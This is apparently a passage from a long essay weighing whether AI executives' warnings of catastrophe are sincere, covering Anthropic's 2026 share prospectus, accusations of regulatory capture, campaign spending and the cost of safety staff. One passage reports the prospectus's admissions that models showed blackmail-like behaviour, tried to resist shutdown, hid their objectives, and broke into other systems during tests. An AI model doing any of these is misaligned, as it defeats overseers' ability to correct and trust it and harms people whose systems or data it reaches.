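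The paper concedes that some distraction is possible, since work on one kind of risk can take money and staff from another. Its examples come mostly from 2023 and 2024, before the warnings became as prominent as they are now, and one of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. But more recent events also count against the distraction argument. Despite years of talk about extinction, local opposition to data centres over land, water and electricity had grown enough by October 2026 for Anthropic to list it as a risk to its business.

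The history of the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe suggests that the industry did not invent it. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine able to improve its own intelligence might rapidly surpass humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the danger, in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton left Google in 2023 largely so that he could criticise AI companies freely. Their sincerity is not evidence that an AI executive is sincere, though, because the executive may have adopted a respectable fear for its usefulness.

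### What Anthropic told the people buying its shares

An executive who exaggerates in an interview risks little more than embarrassment, but investors who lose money can sue if a prospectus misled them about something important or left it out. A US company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, and its officers and directors sign it. Because of the risk of lawsuits, the document includes a long section of "risk factors", the things that could go wrong.

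State of AI argued in September that talk of existential risk had done Anthropic no harm for five years but was "about to acquire a price". If the company's filing described the danger as its own staff did, plaintiffs' lawyers, hostile senators and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) could use the signed document against it. If the filing played the danger down, Hubinger's public statements would contradict it. The article predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory trouble, damage to reputation and lawsuits. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a spoof draft, which said there was "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

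Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Its cover tells investors that Anthropic must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, by Ortutay's count. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, and calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. Length alone is a poor measure of fear, though, because the same comparison gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that is not considered a threat to civilisation.

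The passage that made headlines concerns advanced AI systems that people build or run without enough safeguards and oversight. Such systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them, turn them into weapons or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that this concern exists even "within our organization", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports. Several other admissions are more specific:

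- AI models, including Anthropic's own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown.
- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure whether they behave as intended may decline.
- Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to take administrator control and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.
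- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident.

State of AI's prediction was about half right. The lawyers left the extinction risk in, but many of the passages around it end with harm to the company. For example, if AI progresses faster than Anthropic's ability to evaluate and safeguard it, the stated consequence is possible harm to the business.

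Some readers thought Anthropic's IPO prospectus was candid at the risk of losing business. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. Competitors could certainly use its passages on blackmail and break-ins in their sales pitches. Others gave legal explanations for the warning. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, attributes it to the "evasive minds of corporate defense attorneys", who want to be able to tell a court later that the company had warned everyone. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) attributes it simply to securities law, which requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to people other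 than investors.

The warning is much weaker evidence of belief than its legal setting suggests. Investors sue over dangers that a company hid, but they have little reason to sue over exaggerated ones, which would, if anything, have let them buy shares more cheaply. A company therefore risks a lawsuit mainly by leaving a warning out. Once Hubinger had published his estimate of the extinction risk, competent lawyers would have insisted on the passage even if every member of the board thought him wrong, and its phrase "within our organization" is true whatever Amodei believes.

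Suppose, hypothetically, that 98 of 100 leadership teams that believed such a warning would have filed it in these circumstances, and that 95 of 100 that didn't believe it would have filed it too. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so an observer who initially put the chance that the executives believed the warning at 50% would raise it to 51%. The specific incidents are better evidence, because Anthropic would be in trouble if it had made them up, but they are evidence about how the models behave, not about what the executives fear.

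Mowshowitz, who has written about AI risk for years, thinks the filing is too mild, whereas others found it lurid. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling Anthropic's models mostly as a routine matter. In his reading, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, so it played down the danger "quite a lot", along with its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The passive wording refers to concerns that people have, without putting any particular executive on record as sharing them.

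If Mowshowitz is right, that is some evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing. A prospectus is written for investors who are deciding whether to buy, so if danger attracted them, Anthropic should have emphasized it there more than anywhere else. A critic could answer that executives who sound grave in essays and mild in legal documents are behaving as they would if they didn't believe their own warnings. That isn't convincing either, because lawyers would also have told sincere executives to avoid drama.

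Some of the sales pitch remained. Ortutay judges that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic described the returns on its safety spending as unclear in the September draft, but also said it believed "the market will reward" trustworthy AI.

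### Did the warnings cost Anthropic business?

Some people who worry about AI used to expect that honesty about the risks would ruin an AI company. They thought that if one company admitted to a 10% chance of killing a billion people while a competitor such as Meta dismissed the risk, business customers would surely prefer the competitor, and regulators would target the company that had admitted it. Others doubted this because Amodei had already given such figures in interviews without any visible loss of customers.

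The doubters have been right so far. In the third quarter of 2026, three years after Amodei first gave such figures, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz regards that as a slowdown by the company's standards. He blames unpopular models, problems with data retention and strong competition from OpenAI, and doesn't list fear of extinction as a cause. But the quarter is a weak test of the autumn's louder warnings, because it ended 18 days after Amodei's essay on pacing.

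The share sale came after all of them. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in an initial offering. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the sale price, on a day when US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). At that price the company was worth more than four times its valuation at the start of the year.

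This disproves the prediction of ruin, but it doesn't show that the warnings helped. Customers may have bought Claude because it writes good code, and investors may have bought shares because Claude was selling. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth if Amodei had never mentioned catastrophe. The prediction also assumed that customers who disliked doing business with a company that feared its own product could find a supplier that didn't. That would now be harder, since leaders at Anthropic's main rivals have issued or signed warnings too.

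Amodei's warnings since 2023 have not wrecked his company, so an executive who privately thought the danger was nonsense could have safely issued the same ones. This weakens the warnings as evidence of sincerity. They were slightly better evidence in 2023 than they are today, because the effect on customers was still unknown and issuing them was riskier.

The share price is even weaker evidence of whether investors took the warning seriously. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggested that the range of risks in the filing would make the company unusually hard for investors to judge. Extinction is the easiest of those risks to price. An investor choosing between Anthropic and a supermarket chain would lose everything in either case if humanity died out, so even accepting Hubinger's estimate would be no reason to prefer the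 supermarket. A smaller disaster, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, more than insurers could pay, might bankrupt Anthropic but not the supermarket. The investors who paid $97 a share presumably thought that unlikely, or expected profits large enough to make up for the risk.

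## Are the warnings a bid for rules that shut out rivals?

An executive could profit from a warning that put off customers if it also persuaded lawmakers to pass rules that hurt competitors more. This matters when treating safety headcount as evidence of belief, because such rules would reward companies with large safety teams.

### Why a company might want regulation

Although regulation costs companies money, the Chicago economist Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their regulation and benefit from it. If a government gave an industry cash, new firms would enter to claim a share, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains among the firms already there. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. In one of his examples, the US aviation regulator had not allowed any new trunk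 airlines since 1938.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He also overstated his case. A ProMarket commentary objects to his claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", and Stigler himself accepted that some regulation plainly hurts the industry it covers.

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The blog Conversable Economist (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell up. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do good overall, so a rule that protects big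 firms may still address a real danger.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained how some people can support a law on principle while others support it out of self-interest. As a government economist reviewing proposed regulations, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that he would get rid of the rules. He compared this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws openly, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition.

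In the AI version of Yandle's theory, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the companies are the bootleggers. But Yandle's Baptists mean what they say, and an executive could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. The theory explains why some coalitions succeed, but we can't use it to determine which role a particular executive is playing.

### How a safety team could be part of the bid

Suppose a law requires developers of powerful models to publish risk reports, test for dangerous capabilities and undergo audits, and that this work takes 60 people at $1.5m each, or $90m a year. A company that already has 300 people doing such work may not need to hire anyone. A rival with no safety staff would have to spend the full $90m, which is 45% of its revenue if it earns $200m a year and 0.45% if it earns $20bn. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made this argument in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic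 Armageddon* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic, with its resources, can staff and comply with a complex set of rules, but "a ten-person start-up cannot".

If the warnings are a bid for rules that shut out rivals, the safety team helps by preparing the company for those rules and lending expertise that makes its lobbying more persuasive. In the earlier example with invented figures, being believed was worth $400m a year, and a leadership that didn't believe its own warnings broke even at 400 safety employees. If the rules would also bring the company $500m a year in business from rivals, but only with a large safety team, the break-even point would rise to 900 employees.

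The break-even point also depends on the chance that the law will pass. If that chance is one in five, the expected gain is only $100m and the break-even point is 500 people. A team of 600 would then be evidence of sincerity while Congress was deadlocked, but not once a law was about to pass.

### The accusers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI vendors. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. The same month, LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of the industry.

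The best-known version of this charge came on 14 October 2025 from Sacks, who was then advising the White House on AI. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his claim that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (The Decoder) reports that Clark, whose post had prompted the attack, found it "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei rejected the charge a week later, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Nolan (2025) describes the dispute in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

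In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026), Luccioni and LaCroix make an academic version of this argument. They compare fear of AI with a classic moral panic, in which the authorities stir up alarm about a group of outsiders. They argue that AI companies stir up alarm about their own products, which helps the companies gain political power and a say over regulation. They note that the same companies want relaxed environmental oversight for their data centres. Self-interest would explain wanting strict rules for AI and loose ones for data centres, but so would a sincere belief that rogue AI is a much bigger danger than water use. The paper interprets the companies' behaviour and doesn't test their motives.

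Most of the accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, LeCun's employer gave its models away, and Sacks, as Gizmodo pointed out, made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. All three could lose from the rules they criticise. Their interests don't justify dismissing the charge, but they are a reason to check it against what the companies they accuse have asked for.

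### What the companies asked for

California's SB 1047, the first big test, would have required safety plans and testing for models that cost more than $100m to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, and Musk had supported it. If Altman and Hassabis were warning of extinction to get burdensome rules passed, it is odd that their companies fought the most burdensome bill on offer. (They may have preferred federal rules that they could influence more easily.)

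*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, but the company's position changed. In July 2024 it asked for amendments, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. The law makes developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500m, so a ten-person start-up doesn't need staff to meet them. This is a strong reply to Sacks's complaint about start-ups, at least for that law. But SB 53 largely requires what Anthropic was already doing, so it added little work for the company.

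Exempting small firms doesn't rule out a selfish motive either. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and so tend to get favourable treatment. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. A company seeking protection might have to accept an exemption for start-ups to get its law passed. The exemption does reduce the company's gain, because the law can then burden only rivals that are already large.

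Anthropic's private record looks worse than its public one. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would test the models, and the labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

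The draft would also override some state laws. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The two positions are compatible, since the ban would not have created a federal standard to replace those laws. But the value of replacing state laws with a federal standard depends on how strong that standard is.

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft set a threshold of 10^25 computing operations and a revenue test of $500m. The computing threshold alone would do little to protect start-ups. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach it, which would cost $14m at $2 an hour. Many small AI companies can raise that much, but very few have revenue of $500m, so the revenue test is what would protect them.

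Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

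Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put an existing proposal into legislative language at policymakers' request and left out some things the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company agreed to revise part of the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei has since said that he had not read the draft and that his team went beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

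The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals with regulation, because weak rules would do little to keep them out. It is better evidence of capture in a broader sense, in which a company seeks rules that don't constrain it. In July Miller accused Amodei of seeking rules so strict that only rich companies could follow them, and three months later Hashim accused Anthropic of seeking rules that were too lax. Each accusation could be true of a different proposal. But if a critic treats both strict and lax proposals as proof of capture, no proposal could count as evidence against it.

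The draft is some evidence that the warnings are insincere. Leaders who expected models to become dangerous within a year would presumably want the government to be able to act before the danger was imminent, though they might settle for less if they thought a stronger bill would fail. If Amodei hadn't read the text, the draft is better evidence about his lobbyists than about him, although one might expect a chief executive who feared catastrophe to read it.

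### Money for and against regulation

Campaign spending is easier to interpret because it shows which side a donor wants to win. Leading the Future, a political action committee (a fund that spends money on elections), set out in 2025 to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the committee had more than $100m from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee spent $8.2m opposing Alex Bores, a New York candidate. Public First, a group backed by Anthropic, has funded the other side, including a recent $3m to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

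This spending makes the charge implausible for OpenAI as a whole. If the company's warnings were a plan to bring in regulation, it would not want its president to fund a campaign against regulation. Brockman withdrew a $25m donation after OpenAI staff objected, so the company's leaders and employees evidently disagreed. Anthropic's spending shows that it wants regulation, but it would want that whether it believed its warnings or was trying to shut out rivals.

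### The political price

Anthropic's prospectus contains the most direct counter-evidence. Besides warning of extinction, the company tells investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, writes that this might include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. The company expects to continue its political advocacy anyway.

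Another passage, which Lansing quotes, says that the measures Anthropic advocates "would apply to us and could increase our compliance burdens". That doesn't answer the charge, because a company trying to raise rivals' costs also expects to bear some itself. A more relevant passage says that the rules could slow Anthropic's growth "relative to competitors", the opposite of what a company trying to shut out rivals would want. It also says that regulators have used the company's disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less open competitors.

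Like the warning about extinction, these statements have little downside and are risky to leave out, so they are weak evidence of what anyone believes. The hostility itself is better documented. Trump has called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", and in June 2026 the company had to send senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models, as Fortune (2026) reported. But it is hard to know how much of this was a response to Anthropic's views on regulation, because the company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

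Amodei says that Anthropic backed SB 53 when regulation was very unpopular and supporting it was "politically perilous", and that the company argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. Mowshowitz agrees that this and other safety decisions substantially hurt the company. A company seeking regulatory capture might also accept a year or two of official hostility to get a lucrative law. But a cynical company had less reason to try this in 2025, when such a law seemed unlikely and the hostility was certain. Hashim and Irwin judged that by October 2026 voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation. Supporting it had therefore become less risky, which made that support weaker evidence of sincerity.

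### Telling capture from sincerity

A company's support for a rule is most revealing when the rule would hurt it more than its rivals. A law that applied only to the most capable models would hurt the leading company most, and a requirement that the company supporting it didn't yet meet could also put that company at a disadvantage. SB 53 roughly fits the first description but hardly fits the second. Anthropic's support for controls on chip exports to China is less revealing, because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Its refusal to sell to companies based in China is more revealing, because it gives up revenue.

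Limits on the pace of AI development are hard to judge because the leading company would lose the most progress under them, but they could also protect its lead by slowing everyone. It would help to know whether a company still supported such limits when it was behind, or when they let its rivals catch up.

Another good test would be whether a company helps smaller competitors. A company that feared a catastrophe from anyone's model would want the government to test small firms' models for free and would want every developer to have the company's own testing tools, whereas one that wanted safety rules as a barrier would want neither. If a company also lent safety researchers to competitors that couldn't afford their own, its safety headcount would be much harder to explain as part of a bid for protection from competition.

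## How many people work on safety, and what do they cost?

The best-known count of safety staff comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's short digest of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. The digest gives separate figures for only two of the companies, roughly 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

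Olson called her figures "a rough estimate". Mentat adds that she has not disclosed her method and that nobody has defined which jobs count as safety. Her total is therefore hard to check. If it includes the OpenAI and xAI figures, about 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

An earlier count was much lower. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed 70 organisations that do technical safety research, including companies, universities and charities. He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on it in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.) He estimated that another 500 worked in policy, governance and campaigning. Few of the 600 worked at AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. xAI isn't on his list.

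McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". Several readers thought his guesses were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that his figures for past years were higher than the ones he published in 2022, and suggested that the true total for 2025 might be one and a half to two times his estimate. McAleese replied that the past figures had risen partly because his new model is cruder and assumes every organisation has always had its current staff. He accepted that he could be underestimating fast-growing companies.

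Even if McAleese missed half of OpenAI's technical safety staff, the true figure would be 30, far below 200. The two counts must be based on different definitions, and the gap between them is much larger for OpenAI. The 200 is 13 times his figure for OpenAI, while the 170 left over for Anthropic and Google DeepMind is only about 2.4 times his figure for those two. So we can't use one count to correct the other, or rank the companies by mixing them.

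The companies could settle how many people work on safety by publishing their headcounts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, asked companies for the number of technical staff on each team that works mainly on technical safety research, counting each person once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded to the survey. OpenAI named eight teams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two, all without numbers. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind to this question. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", and its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's restrictions.

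Anthropic can presumably count its safety staff. It may have decent reasons for keeping the number private, since any figure would invite comparisons with rivals that define safety work differently. But Amodei's phrase "a substantial fraction" could describe 5% of Anthropic's efforts or 30%, and the survey answer doesn't narrow the range.

### Why the counts disagree

The share of OpenAI's staff who work on safety depends heavily on how safety staff are defined. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post, put OpenAI's total staff at about 4,500 in March and reported a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The table divides three counts of OpenAI's safety staff by each total. The middle row adds the 10 people McAleese lists under governance at OpenAI.

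| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of 4,500 employees | Share of 8,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers | 15 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, plus governance staff | 25 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| The broad count that Mentat reports | 200 | 4.4% | 2.5% |

The highest share is more than 20 times the lowest. None of these figures is obviously wrong, and a critic and a defender of OpenAI could each pick one honestly. (The two smaller counts date from 2025, so they are probably too low for 2026.)

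Much of the difference must come from which kinds of safety work people include. The Future of Life Institute's survey separates immediate product safety from longer-term research, which has more to do with catastrophe. Its examples of product safety include RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers also use RLHF to make chatbots helpful enough to sell, so a company that counted everyone who works on it could report a large safety team even if none of its employees worried about extinction.

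Counting safety teams misses other safety work. McAleese acknowledges that large numbers of staff may work on safety some of the time, which would raise the true total. If 1,000 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on it, they would do the work of 100 full-time people, but the count would leave out that work. Team counts also miss contractors, such as an outside expert paid to test whether a model will help make a nerve agent. Relabelling existing employees as safety staff, on the other hand, inflates the count.

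Headcount may also become a worse measure of effort as AI does more of the research. OpenAI's answer to the survey lists "Automating Alignment" among its projects. If that project succeeds, the company could do much more safety research with the same number of people, or the same amount with fewer.

Total headcount causes almost as much trouble. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, found that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in 2023. By late November 2026 it had more than 5,000, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, nearly 17 times as many in about three years. McAleese estimates that the number of technical safety workers across the field has been growing by 21% a year. A team at Anthropic that grew at that rate would have grown by almost 80% in three years, while its share of the company's staff fell by roughly nine-tenths.

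Such a fall could happen without the company caring less about safety, because many of the new employees work in sales. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's advertised jobs and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Hiring a salesperson lowers the safety share of all employees but takes nobody away from safety research. Safety's share of research staff would be more informative, because it would show how a company divides the people who could do either safety or other research.

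Fast growth also makes published staff totals outdated within months. Intelligibberish put Anthropic's staff at about 1,500 in March 2026. If that was right, the company more than tripled its staff in eight months, but the figure may well have been old already. If Olson relied on similarly old totals, the true safety share in March was below 3.4%, unless her count of safety staff was old too. Google DeepMind's share also depends on whether the total is its own staff or all of Google's. Almost any safety team would look negligible as a share of Google's staff.

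### What one safety employee costs

Anthropic now spends more than $100,000 per employee per month on staff, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That is more than $1.2m a year, averaged across all roles. A safety researcher may cost more than average, because the same skills are useful for building more capable models and rivals will pay for them. A policy analyst probably costs less. The $1.5m per person per year assumed in earlier examples therefore looks reasonable for a research team, and leaves a little for equipment and other expenses.

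Much of this cost doesn't leave the company as cash. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, uses an amended share prospectus to put the operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 at minus 3%, or 15% excluding pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. The excluded items total about $3.1bn. Donation matching accounts for about $2bn of that, so pay in shares was probably around $1.1bn. Spread over 5,000 people, this is $220,000 each for the quarter, or nearly $900,000 a year. On these figures, Anthropic covers roughly three-quarters of the cost of an average employee with shares. Existing shareholders bear that cost, because each of their shares then represents a smaller part of the company.

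The estimate leaves out most of the computing researchers use. Anthropic spent $9.9bn on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, or nearly $8m a year per employee. Most of that presumably went to serving customers and training models, but a safety team that ran large experiments could easily spend more on computing than on pay.

### A 300-person team at Anthropic

At $1.5m each, 300 safety staff cost $450m a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96bn, according to the amended prospectus, slightly more than the $16.8bn first reported. At that rate, its annual revenue is about $68bn, and the safety team costs 0.7% of that.

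The next table shows the cost of teams of other sizes. The smallest size is McAleese's count for Anthropic, and the second is Olson's average share for the four companies, applied to a staff of 5,000.

| Size of team | Share of 5,000 employees | Yearly cost | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8% | $60m | 0.1% |
| 170 | 3.4% | $255m | 0.4% |
| 300 | 6% | $450m | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 20% | $1.5bn | 2.2% |

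Uncertainty about Anthropic's true safety headcount therefore does not matter very much, because the company can pay its safety staff out of a small part of its revenue whether it has 40 or 1,000. At Hale's average, its entire workforce costs about $6bn a year, which is 9% of revenue and a small part of what the company spends.

Computing accounts for much of Anthropic's spending. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that payments to Musk's SpaceX for computing could reach $3.1bn a month. At that rate, the $450m cost of the safety team would cover less than five days. In October, Fried put Anthropic's computing commitments at $637bn. The amended filing a week later gave $895bn for all purchase commitments and leases, including leases that haven't started yet and agreements signed after September. Of that $895bn, $69.8bn is due within a year, about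 155 times the cost of the safety team.

At the end of September, before its share sale, the company had $95.6bn in cash and $36.3bn in short-term investments, enough to pay 300 safety staff for 293 years. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has spent very little of what it has raised.

The team looks more expensive when compared with profit. Three months of it would cost $112.5m, or 4.4% of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of about $2.5bn for the quarter. On the stricter measure, the company made an operating loss of $567m, which would have been a fifth smaller without such a team. A finance director looking for savings would notice $450m a year. But the $2bn charge for matching donations that quarter would have paid for the team for more than four years, so Anthropic evidently considers sums of this size affordable.

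Another cost is the revenue these people could bring in by doing other work. Fried gives Anthropic's revenue per employee as $6.6m, close to Nvidia's. If 300 safety researchers would each have added that much by working on products, the company is giving up almost $2bn a year, or about 3% of its revenue. This estimate is probably too high for most staff, because revenue also depends on computing power and an extra employee adds less than the average. It could be too low for a few exceptional researchers, whose ideas might improve every model the company sells, but a headcount doesn't show how many of them work on safety.

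Acting on what safety staff recommend can cost more than employing them. Customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue ($1.7bn to $2.3bn) in the first nine months of 2026. Cutting them all off would have cost five to seven times as much as employing 300 safety staff over the same period. Some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, in which someone queries a model a huge number of times to train another one. If so, Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to stop it.

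A payroll of $450m a year is therefore cheap for Anthropic, especially compared with what the company might gain if people believed it. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value had fallen towards $1 trillion by late November. At that value, a 0.05% rise in the share price would add $500m, more than the team's annual payroll.

### The same team at a start-up

Most start-ups could not afford the same 300 people. Anthropic's first large funding round, in May 2021, raised $124m. At $1.5m each a year, 300 safety staff would have spent all of it in 100 days. Pay was presumably much lower then, but even at $400,000 each the money would have lasted only about a year, with nothing left for building a model. Paying in shares would have saved cash but reduced the owners' control, since a year's pay at the higher rate, $450m, is nearly half the value of a $1bn company.

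A start-up would not have room for a safety team of 300. Anthropic itself had only 300 employees in total at the end of 2023. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that the AI start-up Reflection AI now has roughly 320 employees, so a safety team of 300 would leave about 20 people for all other work. Reflection would need only 19 safety staff to match the 6% share that 300 people now represent at Anthropic.

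A raw headcount therefore favours large companies, since 19 people could be a bigger sacrifice for Reflection than 300 are for Anthropic. The share of employees who work on safety corrects for size but not for wealth. Two companies with 6% of their staff on safety may be making very different sacrifices if one has $130bn in the bank and the other has a year's money left. Comparing the cost of safety staff with revenue would help, but many start-ups have almost no revenue. For them, a better measure is how much sooner the money will run out. If a start-up with $50m in the bank spends $25m a year on everything else, adding 10 safety researchers at $500,000 a year each would make its money last 20 months instead of 24.

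By this standard, Anthropic's early safety work looks more impressive than its present payroll, because the company had a safety team before it had a product. But its early funding came partly from people who wanted that work done. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years funding research on the dangers of AI, led the 2021 investment round, and the money was for research into reliable and steerable AI systems. So closing the safety team in 2021 might have cost Anthropic more than keeping it.

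## Why would a company that doubts the risk hire safety staff?

Executives who think talk of extinction is nonsense still need their products to work reliably. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats misbehaving AI more as an "operational risk" than as a science-fiction problem, and says the risk grows as AI agents gain autonomy and access to real systems. A failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower product launches and a loss of trust among business customers. In the formula for costly signals, the savings from avoiding these losses make up v_N, the yearly return on a safety employee to a leadership that doesn't believe its own warnings. The larger these savings are, the weaker a safety team is as evidence that executives believe their warnings.

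### What safety work earns

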